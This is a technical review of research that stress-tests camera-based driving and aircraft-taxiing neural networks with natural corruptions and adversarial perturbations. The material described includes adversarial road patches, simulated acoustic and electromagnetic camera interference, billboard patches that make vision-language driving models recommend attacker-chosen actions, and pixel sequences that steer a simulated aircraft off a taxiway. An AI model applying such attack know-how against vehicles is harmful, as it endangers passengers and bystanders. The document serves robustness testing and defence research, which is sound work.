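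Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, compared common image corruptions at component and system level. At component level, a network labelled each pixel of a street scene as road, vehicle and so on, and was scored on the overlap between the predicted and true regions, with 1 being perfect. At system level, a different network steered and controlled speed directly from camera images in two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car. The car drove ten roads with each corruption applied at five strengths, the strongest just short of making the scene unrecognisable to a person.

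| Corruption | Pixel-labelling score | Runs completed, Udacity | Runs completed, Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Impulse noise (stray bright and dark pixels) | 0.41 | 96% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.43 | 86% | 98% |
| Fog | 0.56 | 54% | 90% |
| Snow | 0.64 | 30% | 96% |
| Changed contrast | 0.66 | 90% | 52% |
| False colours | 0.50 | 24% | 82% |

Impulse noise had one of the worst component scores but hardly affected the driving. Snow barely changed the component score, yet the car failed on 70% of its runs in Udacity. Some of this mismatch must come from using different networks at the two levels, so it doesn't prove that testing the driving network as a component would have given misleading results. Results also differed between the simulators. Lambertenghi and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' physics, since Udacity models wheel friction and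 Donkey Car moves the vehicle more directly, but each simulator also had its own trained network.

Noise may have done so little harm because the steering errors it causes often cancel out if it changes from frame to frame, as in the random case at 65 mph. Under Gaussian noise in Udacity, a measure of sideways wobble rose from 2.8% to 44.8% on the completed runs, yet the car usually stayed on the road. Fog or a colour shift looks much the same in every frame, so it can push the steering in one direction throughout a bend. Lambertenghi and colleagues did not test this explanation.

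An attacker can cause a steady error in one direction without changing the whole scene, by choosing road stains that all mislead the system in that direction. Natural perturbations, however, can be stronger and last for hours.

Retraining helped against simulated weather. Lambertenghi and colleagues trained the driving network further on artificially corrupted images and tested it on 15 new roads in the Udacity simulator. It left the road 6 times instead of 12 in fog and 3 times instead of 9 in snow. In clear weather, failures also fell from 5 to 3, but the wobble on successful runs more than doubled. The extra training included two additional roads, and the researchers did not compare it with extra training on clean images, so some of the improvement may come from more training alone.

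### The driver as a barrier

A Level 2 driver can make up for an error only by noticing it, reacting and bringing the car back before it reaches the hazard:

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{react}} + t_{\text{recover}} < t_{\text{hazard}}.$$

The 2.5 seconds in the dirty-road study cover only the time a driver needs to notice a hazard and react. Sato and colleagues took the figure from a Californian handbook for commercial drivers, which allows 1.75 seconds to perceive a hazard and 0.75 to 1 second to act. The handbook figure is for braking in a car that the driver is already controlling. Sato and colleagues argue that taking over the steering from an automated system is similar, because the driver's hands are passive, and that it probably takes longer. They cite a simulator study of Tesla's Autopilot in which 40% of drivers failed to prevent a crash that came 6.2 seconds after the system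 stopped working.

The patch moved the car to the lane line in 0.9 seconds, so a driver who waits for the car to swerve will almost certainly be too late to keep it in the lane. The driver may still recover on an empty road with a wide shoulder, but an oncoming lorry leaves no time to do so. In the Camry test, the forward collision warning sounded before only five of the ten impacts, on average 0.46 seconds ahead.

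A driver could avoid the problem by taking over before reaching the patch, but few people seem likely to. Sato and colleagues showed 100 people still images of the approach and asked whether they would take control. Even with the most visible patch, fewer than 25% said yes one second before the car would leave the lane. At 2.5 seconds before, no more people said yes for the two fainter patches than for a clean road repair. The researchers had excluded anyone who would take over on the unaltered road, so the participants were fairly comfortable with the system.

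This may be because people overestimate how well the software detects lanes on the dirty road, as Zhang, Chen and Xiong found in an online survey of another 100 drivers (*Human Drivers’ Situation Awareness of Autonomous Driving Under Physical-world Attacks*). After watching a video of the simulated crash, several participants thought the car had hit ice, and most did not suspect an attack. Of the 43 who saw this video, 79% wanted an alert. Another 57 watched a simulated car overshoot a stop sign with an adversarial pattern on it, and 54 of them said the car had stopped at the sign. Both surveys used pictures and videos, so neither measured how quickly people would take over in a moving car.

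Drivers can be relied on to back up a supervised system mainly when the danger is visible in advance or develops slowly, which rules out sudden steering errors. Fog is visible in advance, but the driver has to know that the system handles it badly. A slowly shrinking gap in steady traffic gives drivers time to respond if they are watching, though the 40% failure rate at 6.2 seconds suggests that many are not.

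Designers could slow the steering to give the driver more time, but they would have to slow it a lot because the car's sideways shift grows roughly with the cube of the time. By the formula for the steering limit, delaying the lane crossing at 45 mph from 0.95 to 2.5 seconds would require steering about 17 times more slowly. The wheel would then need 14 seconds to turn by 20°, which is too slow for many bends.

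The alternative is to compare the detected lane with an independent source. Sato and colleagues suggest using detailed maps of lane lines, which would be cheaper for ordinary cars than adding lidar, but errors in the car's estimated position could cause false alarms. Even if an alert came as soon as the steering error began, the driver would have only 0.9 seconds to react, so the check would have to limit the steering itself.

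## Driving models without separate perception

The attacks described so far target networks whose output a tester can check, such as a list of boxes, the position of a lane or the distance to the car ahead. An end-to-end driving model goes straight from camera images, often combined with lidar data and a satellite position, to either a path, given as a few waypoints, or steering, throttle and brake commands. Designers train the whole network together to drive well, so its parts pass each other long lists of numbers with no agreed meaning. In a research model called Transfuser, for example, 512 numbers summarise the scene around the car.

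Such a model doesn't output pedestrian detections, so testers can't count how many pedestrians it misses. They can measure how far an attack bends the planned path, but like a detector's score, this doesn't show whether the car would crash. In *Off the Rails* (2026), a perturbation of at most 8 grey levels had a 100% attack success rate against four planners, but collision rates of only 25.8% to 50.7%. Testers can instead let the model drive in a simulator and score the whole drive.

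### Scoring a simulated drive

In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) did this with Transfuser and a similar model, Interfuser. Both combine cameras with lidar. Interfuser also outputs a map of nearby objects, which a hand-written safety controller uses to limit the car's actions, so it is not purely end-to-end. The models drove a 1,130-metre route through dense traffic in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, at 20 steps per second.

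CARLA's standard driving score is the percentage of the route completed, *R*, multiplied by a penalty factor for every infraction:

$$\text{driving score} = R \times 0.5^{n_1} \times 0.6^{n_2} \times 0.65^{n_3} \times 0.7^{n_4} \times 0.8^{n_5}.$$

The exponents are the numbers of collisions with pedestrians, collisions with vehicles, collisions with fixed objects, red lights run and stop signs run. A perfect drive scores 100.

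The researchers perturbed only the camera images, in three ways. The first was blur, as if sound waves had disturbed the camera's image stabiliser. The second was coloured stripes, as if electromagnetic interference had reached the camera's circuits. The third was a faint digital pattern, limited to 4 or 8 grey levels, that makes object detectors report ghost objects. None of the attacks was tailored to the two driving models. Each perturbation affected every frame, every fourth frame or every eleventh. The table gives a selection of the results:

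| Model | Perturbation | Route completed | Collisions | Red lights run | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfuser | None | 100% | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Transfuser | Blur, every frame | 65% | 11 | 3 | 0.13 |
| Transfuser | Blur, every 11th frame | 100% | 2 | 0 | 36 |
| Transfuser | Ghosts (8 levels), every frame | 100% | 5 | 1 | 5.4 |
| Transfuser | Severe stripes, every frame | 0.26% | 0 | 0 | 0.26 |
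| Interfuser | None | 74% | 0 | 0 | 74 |
| Interfuser | Blur, every frame | 9% | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Interfuser | Blur, every 11th frame | 100% | 0 | 1 | 70 |
| Interfuser | Ghosts (8 levels), every frame | 100% | 1 | 0 | 50 |
| Interfuser | Severe stripes, every frame | 100% | 1 | 0 | 60 |

Over all 18 attacked settings for each model, Transfuser collided with something in 14 and Interfuser in 10.

These results appear to come from a single run per setting, including the settings without an attack, which is too few to attribute individual collisions to the perturbation. Sahu and colleagues point out that a slight change in one command can alter how the surrounding traffic behaves, so each run becomes a different drive. Interfuser timed out without an attack because it kept stopping unnecessarily, yet it finished the route in 16 of its 18 attacked runs, three of them with a perfect score. The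 attack surely caused the 11 collisions under constant blur, but one or two collisions under a milder perturbation might also have happened without an attack.

Stronger interference did not reliably make the driving worse either. With mild, medium and severe stripes in every frame, Transfuser scored 13, 70 and 0.26. *Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?* (Liao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) had measured how the same kind of simulated stripes affect object detection. On city streets, one network's precision fell from 77% without stripes to 68%, 49% and 31% as the stripes got stronger. Sahu and colleagues suggest that the effect on driving depends on whether a stripe covers something important at that moment.

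### Standing still and crashing

Transfuser's two lowest scores, 0.13 and 0.26, are almost the same but come from opposite failures. Under constant blur, the car drove about 730 metres and hit 11 things. Under severe stripes, it moved 3 metres and then stood still until the simulator ended the run. A stationary car doesn't run anyone over, though it can block an ambulance or get hit from behind.

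A run with a much higher score can have a worse outcome. The penalty factor depends on what the car hit, so readers can often work that out from the published figures. Interfuser scored 50 under the ghost attack because it completed the route but had one collision with a factor of 0.5, which means that it hit a pedestrian. By the same arithmetic, Interfuser hit a pedestrian in 4 of its 18 attacked runs and Transfuser in only 1. Sahu and colleagues conclude that Interfuser's performance degraded less because of its safety controller. That is true of the score, but these few runs don't show that Interfuser was safer for pedestrians.

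Because the penalties are multiplied, each further crash also lowers the score by less. On a completed route, the first collision with a vehicle lowers it by 40 points and the fifth by about 5. The score also does not depend on impact speed. A car that stops early has less road on which to crash. Under constant blur, Interfuser had only 2 collisions to Transfuser's 11, but it covered just 104 metres, so its collision rate was higher, at 19 per kilometre compared with 15.

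*BLUE* (2026), which proposes a driving model, describes how Bench2Drive, a newer benchmark based on CARLA, separately reports the car's speed relative to surrounding traffic. This helps to identify a car that crawls. A safety assessment would still need collisions per kilometre, by type and speed, and a separate count of unnecessary stops.

### Errors that fade and errors that last

The cars recovered quickly from steering errors in the *AD²* runs. Without an attack, Transfuser's average distance from the lane centre was 0.23 metres. Blur in every frame raised it to 1.47 metres, but it was 0.13 metres with blur in every fourth frame and 0.22 metres with blur in every eleventh. For Interfuser, the average was 5.13 metres under constant blur and at most 0.19 metres under intermittent blur. The models plan a new path at every step, so a clean frame lets them steer back towards the lane before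 a brief error has moved the car far.

Speed errors should fade too. A car that wrongly accelerates at 3 metres per second squared for one frame gains only 0.15 m/s, which it can correct over the next ten clean frames. Yet Transfuser had at least one collision in each of the six settings that perturbed every eleventh frame. Sahu and colleagues take this as evidence that fewer than two perturbed frames a second can destabilise driving. It could also mean that Transfuser often crashes in this traffic anyway, and repeated runs without an attack would have settled the question.

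*Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a sharp difference between stopping and steering. The team designed patches for three other CARLA models, TCP, NEAT and Rails, using each network's weights but leaving the rest of the software unchanged. All three models stopped for a patch on a straight road and failed to complete the route. The result for TCP was the same in three repetitions.

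The steering patches also fooled the networks, but the cars stayed in their lanes. TCP and NEAT both have a rule that uses satellite positioning to compare the direction of the planned path with the direction to the next point on the route. If the two differ too much, the car steers towards the route point instead. Even when Wong and colleagues replaced the network's output with a constant left turn, the rule kept the car in its lane. With the rule switched off, the patch made TCP leave its lane. NEAT still followed the bend, probably because the controller that turns waypoints into steering commands smoothed out the error.

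For TCP, this rule alone makes steering attacks impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town. But the rule depends on a correct satellite position, and Wong and colleagues assumed that the attacker could not falsify it.

No rule overrode the decision to stop. Stopping also tends to prolong itself, because a car standing in front of a patch receives nearly the same image in every later frame, whereas a car that swerves gets a different view soon afterwards. Intermittent interference doesn't prolong a stop in this way. Severe stripes in every frame immobilised Transfuser, but with the same stripes in every fourth frame it completed the route without an infraction.

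### Detecting the perturbation

Sahu and colleagues also trained a small network, called AD², to recognise attacked images. It compares the overlapping views of three cameras with each other and with the previous frame, and labels the current images as clean or as one of the three attacks. They trained it on 11,210 pairs of frames from one route and tested it on 4,450 from another, where it labelled every pair correctly. An older detector, CyberDet, labelled 98.1% correctly. On a workstation graphics card, AD² takes 0.16 milliseconds per check and CyberDet takes 0.26, both negligible when a new frame arrives every 50 milliseconds.

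Perfect accuracy on this test is limited evidence that the detector is reliable. The test included 1,780 clean samples, and zero false alarms among them is compatible with a true rate of about 1 in 600, or two false alarms a minute at 20 frames a second. The network had also trained on the same three attacks used in the test. Methods that learned only what clean images look like could tell blurred images from clean ones, but not images with ghosts or stripes, so the network may well miss an unfamiliar attack. Sahu and colleagues did not test attackers who know about the detector and try to evade it, which they consider difficult to do with sound or radio waves.

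They leave the response to an alarm for later work and suggest a backup controller that parks the car safely. Without that controller, they have no driving scores with the detector in use. An attacker could also easily stop a car that halts at every alarm by triggering one.

### Models that drive with language

A vision-language model takes images and text and produces text. In a driving version, the text may describe the scene and recommend an action, or further layers may convert the model's output into waypoints. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that tested stop signs, attacked one such model, LMDrive, in CARLA in *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Vision Language Models for Autonomous Driving*. Without access to LMDrive's internals, they perturbed the camera images every 50 frames by up to a tenth of the brightness range, about 25 grey levels. They compared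 their attack with an older one, ZOO-Adam, repeating each test three times and averaging the results.

| Attack | Route completed | Combined penalty factor | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% ± 6.7 | 0.86 ± 0.07 | 49.3 ± 0.5 |
| New attack | 54.6% ± 2.1 | 0.77 ± 0.02 | 40.0 ± 0.9 |
| ZOO-Adam | 51.8% ± 8.1 | 0.89 ± 0.05 | 44.1 ± 4.8 |

The new attack shortened the drives slightly and increased the penalty for infractions. ZOO-Adam lowered the score only by shortening the drives, since its penalty factor was no worse than without an attack. With three runs and such widely spread results, it is uncertain how much each factor contributed. The drop in the overall score under the new attack is clearer, but LMDrive drove poorly even without an attack, completing only 59% of the route. In *ReasonBreak*, a study of models that write out their reasoning, successful attacks added about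 three or four collisions. But one model also drove poorly without an attack, leaving the road so often that the attacks' effect on off-road driving was hard to isolate.

Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) report larger effects in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*. They placed patches on a simulated bus shelter and a motorway billboard. Three vision-language models then recommended the attacker's chosen action in 73.5% to 76.0% of frames, compared with 3.8% to 6.3% without a patch. They call the experiment closed-loop, but they scored the recommendation in each frame and do not report any collisions.

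Fernandez and colleagues' claim that these errors last too long for filtering to help is also doubtful. On the motorway, one model's longest unbroken run of errors averaged 7.8 frames. With frames half a second apart, that is 3.4 seconds. At the stated 85 km/h, the car would cover 80 metres in that time, the whole distance over which the billboard is visible. But the researchers write that the patches worked only between 5 and 30 metres away, so the car must have been slower than stated or the frames closer together.

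### From the simulator to the road

Simulators can make an attack look easier than it is. CARLA's lighting bleached the colours of Wong and colleagues' patches, so they switched off its effect on the patch. An attacker could not switch off the effect of changing sunlight on a printed patch. Patches that Wong and colleagues had not adjusted for colour and brightness also failed. The evidence for the stripes is better. Liao and colleagues compared their simulation with 300 photographs taken under real electromagnetic interference and found no significant difference in how much the two lowered detectors' precision. This suggests that the simulated images are realistic, but it doesn't show how a car would respond to them.

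The models are also research prototypes, and Transfuser, Interfuser, TCP, NEAT and Rails date from 2021 to 2023. Newer models still drive far from perfectly in simulation, even without an attack. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists Bench2Drive scores of 85.9 for SimLingo and 77.7 for ORION, which succeeds on only 54.6% of routes. A production car may have further safeguards, such as a separate emergency brake, and an attacker would not have its network's weights. It is unknown how much either would help against these attacks.

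Most of the physical evidence comes from tests with toy vehicles. Wang and colleagues put printed patches on a miniature stop sign and an obstacle vehicle on a small indoor track. Two robot vehicles, steered by a pair of language models, completed 13 of 18 runs without a collision when there were no patches and 2 of 18 with them. The difference is too large to be due to chance, but the researchers didn't test a random printed pattern, which might also have confused the models.

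In the closest test with a full-size car, a Camry running openpilot hit cardboard boxes. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues list openpilot as an end-to-end system, but the version in that test still produced lane lines, and the test did not use a patch. *DrivingBench* (2026) lets general-purpose vision-language models drive a real Toyota Corolla, but it measures how well they drive, not how they respond to adversarial examples.

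## Aircraft taxiing by camera

Keeping an aircraft on the centreline of a taxiway is similar to keeping a car in its lane, but the aircraft moves more slowly and usually has no traffic close by. The task is simple enough that several teams have analysed the whole loop from camera to steering, using TaxiNet, an experimental system from Boeing. A camera on the right wing films the ground ahead. A neural network uses each image to estimate the cross-track error (the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline) and the heading error (the angle between the aircraft's direction and the centreline). A hand-written controller turns the two estimates into a steering angle.

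In one research version, the steering angle is

$$\phi = -0.74\,\hat p - 0.44\,\hat\theta ,$$

where *p̂* is the estimated cross-track error in metres and *θ̂* the estimated heading error in degrees. If the network always places the aircraft 2 metres too far left, the aircraft settles 2 metres to the right of the centreline. If the heading estimate is always wrong by 10°, the two terms cancel only when the aircraft is 5.9 metres from the centreline (10 × 0.44/0.74), and it then taxis parallel to it. As with lane centring, an error that changes sign from one image to the next does much less.

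Errors in taxiing take longer to become dangerous than errors on a motorway. At 5 m/s, the speed in several of these studies, an aircraft pointing 10° away from the centreline needs about 9 seconds to drift 8 metres sideways. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) describes how hidden or faded markings could mislead the network, so that the aircraft strays too far from the centreline and runs off the side of the runway. Safeguards such as a runtime monitor, a switch away from the neural network or emergency braking could prevent this. The paper's illustrative target is at most one such runway excursion in a million taxi operations.

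### Four thousand simulated runs

Boeing's main requirement for TaxiNet was that it keep the aircraft within 1.5 metres of the centreline. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues tested this in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), using VerifAI, a toolkit that searches for conditions in which a system with a neural network fails. They connected it to X-Plane, a flight simulator, which drew the camera images and moved the aircraft. Boeing did not at first tell them which images it had used to train the network, so they did not know where to expect gaps in the training data.

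Each run lasted 30 seconds. VerifAI varied the aircraft's starting position and direction, the clouds, the rain and the time of day. The aircraft could start up to 8 metres from the centreline and point up to 30° away from it, so it had 10 seconds to get within 1.5 metres and then had to stay there. For the stricter rule of staying within 1.5 metres throughout, the toolkit scores a run by its worst moment:

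$$\rho = \min_t \big(1.5 - |p(t)|\big).$$

A negative score means a violation, and the score's magnitude is the size of the violation in metres. The toolkit can use these scores to steer its search towards worse conditions, which it could not do with only pass-or-fail results.

In over 4,000 random runs using TaxiNet, the aircraft met the requirement in 55.2% and left the runway entirely in 9.1%. The starting positions were harsher than in normal taxiing, so these rates don't apply to ordinary use. Fremont and colleagues then repeated the failed runs with the true position and heading in place of the network's estimates, and the aircraft met the requirement every time. This shows that the controller could handle the difficult starts and that all the failures came from the network.

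Some causes of failure were easy to identify. The system consistently failed in the dim light of early morning. About 1,450 metres along the runway, where another runway crosses it and interrupts the markings, the aircraft veered more than 30 metres off the centreline.

The poor results on clear afternoons were more puzzling, because the images were bright and sharp. Fremont and colleagues noticed that the aircraft's own shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. When they repeated the runs with shadows switched off in the simulator, the fluctuations disappeared. Tyre marks had a negligible effect, although they might be expected to confuse a network that looks for lines.

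A shadow looks much the same in every image while the aircraft keeps its direction, so the errors it causes can add up, as they can with fog on the road.

### What retraining fixed

Fremont and colleagues then trained new versions of the network on images from varied conditions, keeping the number of training images the same.

| Training images | Requirement met | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
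| Random conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Conditions spread evenly over the range | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra weight on the intersection and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

Spreading the conditions evenly instead of at random hardly changed how often the aircraft met the 1.5-metre requirement, but it cut runway departures by a factor of six. A developer who checked only the 1.5-metre requirement would have missed most of the benefit.

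Retraining removed the dependence on light and clouds but did not eliminate errors at the intersection, where the aircraft typically strayed by several metres even with the last version of the network. That version also did worse than the others on the rest of the runway. Adding intersection images to an already retrained network lowered the share of successful runs from 82% to 73%. Fremont and colleagues say that a 14% failure rate is not good enough for a safety-critical system, and that TaxiNet was a prototype never meant for deployment.

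### Searching for the right sequence of errors

In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) searched over changes to the pixels, whereas VerifAI searched over conditions that occur at real airports. They used adaptive stress testing, which looks for the most likely sequence of disturbances that makes a system fail. They trained their own small network for the same task, with grey images of only 8 by 16 pixels. The simulated aircraft, a Cessna, taxied at 5 m/s and took one image per second. In 400 ordinary runs, it was never much more than a metre from the centreline after 20 seconds.

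The search has two parts. For a single image *x*, a verification tool finds the perturbation *d* that changes the steering command *f* the most, while changing no pixel by more than *δ*:

$$\max_{d}\; f(x+d) - f(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|d\|_\infty \le \delta .$$

The tool can only check whether a change of a given size is possible, so the program runs it with different sizes to narrow down the largest possible change. The same procedure finds the largest change in the other direction. Another algorithm then chooses, second by second, which direction to use. It simulates many sequences and spends most of its computation on the promising ones. For each image, it has to choose only a direction and a strength instead of 128 pixel values.

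With pixel values from 0 to 1, and a failure defined as more than 10 metres from the centreline, the results for the full-strength pushes were:

| Largest change to a pixel | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.020 | Stayed within 5 m |
| 0.027 | No failure found |
| 0.028 | Left the taxiway after 26 s |
| 0.035 | Left the taxiway after 21 s |
| 0.040 | Left the taxiway after 11 s |

A change of 0.028 is about 7 grey levels out of 255. Pushing the same way in every image was enough at 0.040 but not at 0.035, where the successful sequence first turned the aircraft right and then sharply left. With more strengths to choose from, the search made the aircraft swing back and forth across the centreline until it left the taxiway. A test that applies the worst perturbation to each image in one fixed direction would have missed these failures, and a robustness proof for a single image does not cover such sequences.

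Random noise of the same size had far less effect. For each image, Julian and colleagues tried 5,000 random perturbations of up to 0.035 and used the one with the greatest effect, but the aircraft never strayed more than 5 metres.

The successful sequences steered the aircraft across the centreline in the gap between two painted dashes, where the network was easiest to mislead. When Julian and colleagues replayed the same sequence from other starting points, the aircraft reached the edge only if it crossed in a gap. The perturbations also darkened the lines along the taxiway's edges. These results suggest testing natural conditions such as worn dashes and dirty edge lines, which an analysis of randomly chosen single images might not have identified.

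The claim to find the most likely failure needs some caution because it rests on assumed likelihoods. Julian and colleagues assume that small changes are more likely than large ones, following a bell curve, and that the worst change of a given size is as likely as any other change of that size. By this measure, eleven large changes in a row were more likely than 26 smaller ones. Nobody measured how often conditions on a taxiway produce either sequence, so the likelihoods can be used to rank the sequences but not to predict an accident rate.

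An attacker would also need access to the images inside the aircraft's computer, and would have to compute a new perturbation every second. *GUARDIAN* (2026) tests a defence against such an attack, in which a perturbation of 0.021 made a similar simulated aircraft exceed its safety limits. The proposed filter tracks a set of possible positions rather than a single estimate, and overrides the steering if any of them is about to become unsafe. In the example, it ordered a full turn to the right and the aircraft stayed within its limits.

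Random noise can still prevent the aircraft from meeting a tighter requirement. Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues (2024) tested this with *SAVER*, a toolbox for statistical checks on neural networks. They started the simulated Cessna 5 metres off the centreline and added noise to every image. The aircraft had to be within 1 metre of the centreline after 100 metres of taxiing, with a probability of at least 90%. After 381 runs, which took two hours, they could not confirm that it met this requirement. To do so, they would have had to widen the limit to about 1.9 metres.

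Such testing can't establish that a failure is very rare, because it would take too many runs. With 381 runs, the estimated probability may be off by 10 percentage points. Reducing that error to 0.1 points takes 3.8 million runs, which would last over two years at the same pace. Even then, the error would be a thousand times larger than a failure probability of one in a million.

### Working backwards from the runway's edge

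In *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty and Bansal (2022) defined failure as being 10 metres or more from the centreline, then worked backwards to find every position and heading that leads to it. A search through simulated runs works forwards, from the conditions to any failure that results.

Let *l*(*x*) be the distance from state *x* to the edge, negative once the aircraft is past it. The value of a state is the smallest distance the aircraft will ever have if it starts there and follows its own camera. If *x′* is the state a moment later, then

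$$V(x) = \min\{\,l(x),\; V(x')\,\}.$$

All states with *V* ≤ 0 eventually lead off the runway. This rule has the advantage of reusing results. To find the next state *x′* from *x*, the program needs only one image from the simulator and one steering command from the controller. The value of *x′* covers everything after that, so the program doesn't need to simulate the rest of the run.

Chakraborty and Bansal applied this to a grid of 101 positions across the runway, 101 along it and 101 headings. The computation took about 6.5 hours, whereas they estimate that simulating a run from every grid point would take 67.5 days. For comparison, they computed the same set for a network that always estimates perfectly. If a state is dangerous only with the real network, a perception error must be the cause.

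One such group of states lay on the right-hand side, about 110 metres along the runway. From there, the network mistook a marking at the side of the runway for the centreline and steered towards it until the aircraft left the runway. When Chakraborty and Bansal covered the marking in the images with the colour of the runway, the aircraft returned to the centre. The aircraft also returned safely at night, because the marking was too dark for the camera, but the error came back when they pasted a brighter version of the marking into the night images. Near the left edge, 190 metres along, the aircraft left the runway at night but not in the morning, because the network failed to detect the poorly lit centreline.

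The side marking works like an adversarial patch, although nobody designed it as one. A random search hit this failure about once in 145 runs, or about every 15 minutes at 6 seconds of computing per run, so random testing would also have found it. But the tester would have had one unexplained failure among many, whereas the reachable set shows a cluster of dangerous states around one place.

The results hold for only one runway under one kind of light, and each new condition requires a new set of images. The grid is an approximation, so a state between two safe grid points could still be dangerous.

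Another way to analyse the loop is to replace the camera with a generator that produces images from the aircraft's position. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) describes an earlier generator for taxiing that uses two additional numbers to represent everything in the image that can vary at a fixed position. Two numbers are unlikely to cover every shadow and marking, and a proof about such a system applies to the real one only to the extent that the generated images match real images.

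### A Markov chain in place of the camera

None of these methods gives the probability of an accident under ordinary conditions. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, estimated this probability for Boeing's network, using limits supplied by Boeing. An aircraft more than 8 metres from the centreline leaves the taxiway, and one pointing more than 35° away from the centreline's direction becomes hard to manoeuvre.

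They first divided positions into five bands and headings into three. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) uses the same division and gives the boundaries. "Centre" means within 1.6 metres of the centreline, "left" and "right" extend to 4.8 metres, and "far left" and "far right" extend to 8 metres. "Straight" means a heading within about 11.7° of the centreline's direction.

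They then ran the network on 11,108 images with known positions and counted how often it put each image in each band. The result is a confusion matrix, a table of true against estimated values. For position it was:

| True position | Images | Read as far left | Left | Centre | Right | Far right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far left | 398 | 25.4% | 36.4% | 38.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Left | 2,693 | 0.4% | 36.8% | 62.7% | 0.1% | 0% |
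| Centre | 4,084 | 0% | 1.0% | 84.2% | 14.8% | 0% |
| Right | 3,304 | 0% | 0.1% | 33.9% | 65.8% | 0.2% |
| Far right | 629 | 0% | 0% | 24.0% | 40.4% | 35.6% |

And for heading:

| True heading | Images | Read as left | Straight | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,101 | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 7,035 | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 1,972 | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

The network is most accurate near the centreline, probably because its training images mostly showed aircraft following that line. It rarely confuses left with right, but it often places an aircraft in the centre when the aircraft is off to one side.

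These tables replace both the camera and the network. At each step, the model randomly draws an estimated position and an estimated heading, using the probabilities in the table rows for the true position and heading. A simple controller then uses these estimates to turn the aircraft left, turn it right or hold its course. For example, if the estimates place the aircraft in the centre and heading left, the controller turns it right. If the estimated position is on the left, the controller turns it right unless the estimated heading is already to the right.

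Finally, the model updates the aircraft's position and heading. An aircraft that is heading left and holds course moves one band to the left. If it turns left from a straight heading, it also moves one band to the left, and its heading changes. An aircraft that moves outwards from an outermost band has left the taxiway, and one that turns further left when already heading left has exceeded the 35° limit.

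This is a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. A program called a model checker adds up the probabilities of all the paths that end in a failure. This took less than 0.1 seconds for 30 steps.

### Working through the model

Păsăreanu and colleagues plot the failure probabilities as curves without listing the values. The probabilities in this part come from an independent calculation using their published code.

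At the centre and heading straight, no single misreading causes a failure, because the worst it can do is move the aircraft into the next band. At the far left and heading straight, the aircraft leaves the taxiway if the controller turns left. In the measured data, that requires the network to estimate the position as the centre and the heading as right. The chance is

$$0.382 \times 0.021 \approx 0.8\%.$$

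If the aircraft is already heading left, holding course is enough to leave the taxiway. The controller does so if it takes the aircraft to be in the centre and heading straight:

$$0.382 \times 0.043 \approx 1.6\%.$$

The aircraft is much more likely to leave the runway from the far right. If its heading is straight, the chance of leaving on the next step is 0.240 × 0.304, or 7.3%. If it is heading right, the chance is 17.2%, because two combinations of errors make the controller hold its course. The difference between the two sides comes mostly from the heading table. The network often mistakes a straight heading for a left one, which makes the controller turn right, but it almost never makes the opposite mistake. Păsăreanu and colleagues suspect that the camera's position is the cause. Chakraborty and Bansal also found more dangerous states on the right, which they attribute to the camera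 being on the right wing, where it has a narrower view of the runway from that side.

Starting at the centre and heading straight, the aircraft needs at least three steps to leave the taxiway. It leaves on the right in three steps if it turns right (26.6%) and then holds its course twice (19.9%, then 17.2%), which gives a chance of about 0.9%. The chance of leaving on the left adds almost nothing. Over ten steps, the chance of leaving the taxiway grows to 7.9%, and the chance of exceeding 35° is 9.6%.

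Those risks are far above a target of one in a million for a whole taxi operation, but they come from a crude model of a prototype. In the model, the aircraft jumps a 3.2-metre band in a single step, and a step has no fixed duration. The results are more useful for comparing situations, such as left with right, than for predicting how often an aircraft using TaxiNet would leave a real taxiway.

The model also treats successive errors as independent, which is as doubtful here as it was for stop signs. In the extreme case, whatever causes the third error also causes the first two. The chance of leaving the taxiway in three steps is then 17.2%, the smallest of the three error probabilities, instead of 0.9%.

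The zeros in the tables are also uncertain. None of the 398 images from the far left led the network to report a position on the right, which shows with 95% confidence only that such errors occur in fewer than about 0.75% of cases. A rate just below that would raise the 0.8% risk at the far left to about 1.3%. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals to account for the limited number of images, but left out errors that never occurred in the data because including them made the computation much slower. In the one case they could compare, including these errors changed the result very little. Even without them, the computation could not get beyond a setting of four steps within two hours.

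### A check on each image

Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested a runtime monitor. Using 5,554 separate images, they looked for patterns inside the network that appeared only when the network's estimate was wrong by more than 1 metre or 5°. One such pattern, a set of conditions on the activity of several artificial neurons, held for 755 images. During operation, the monitor rejects any image that matches one of the selected patterns and takes another. After ten rejections in a row, the system aborts.

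Of the 11,108 images, 82.1% passed. Among these, the network chose the right position band in 65.8% of cases instead of 62.4%, and the right heading band in 76% instead of 70%. The same calculation as before shows what these modest gains do for the aircraft:

| Starting at the centre, heading straight | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the taxiway within 3 steps | 0.9% | 0.4% |
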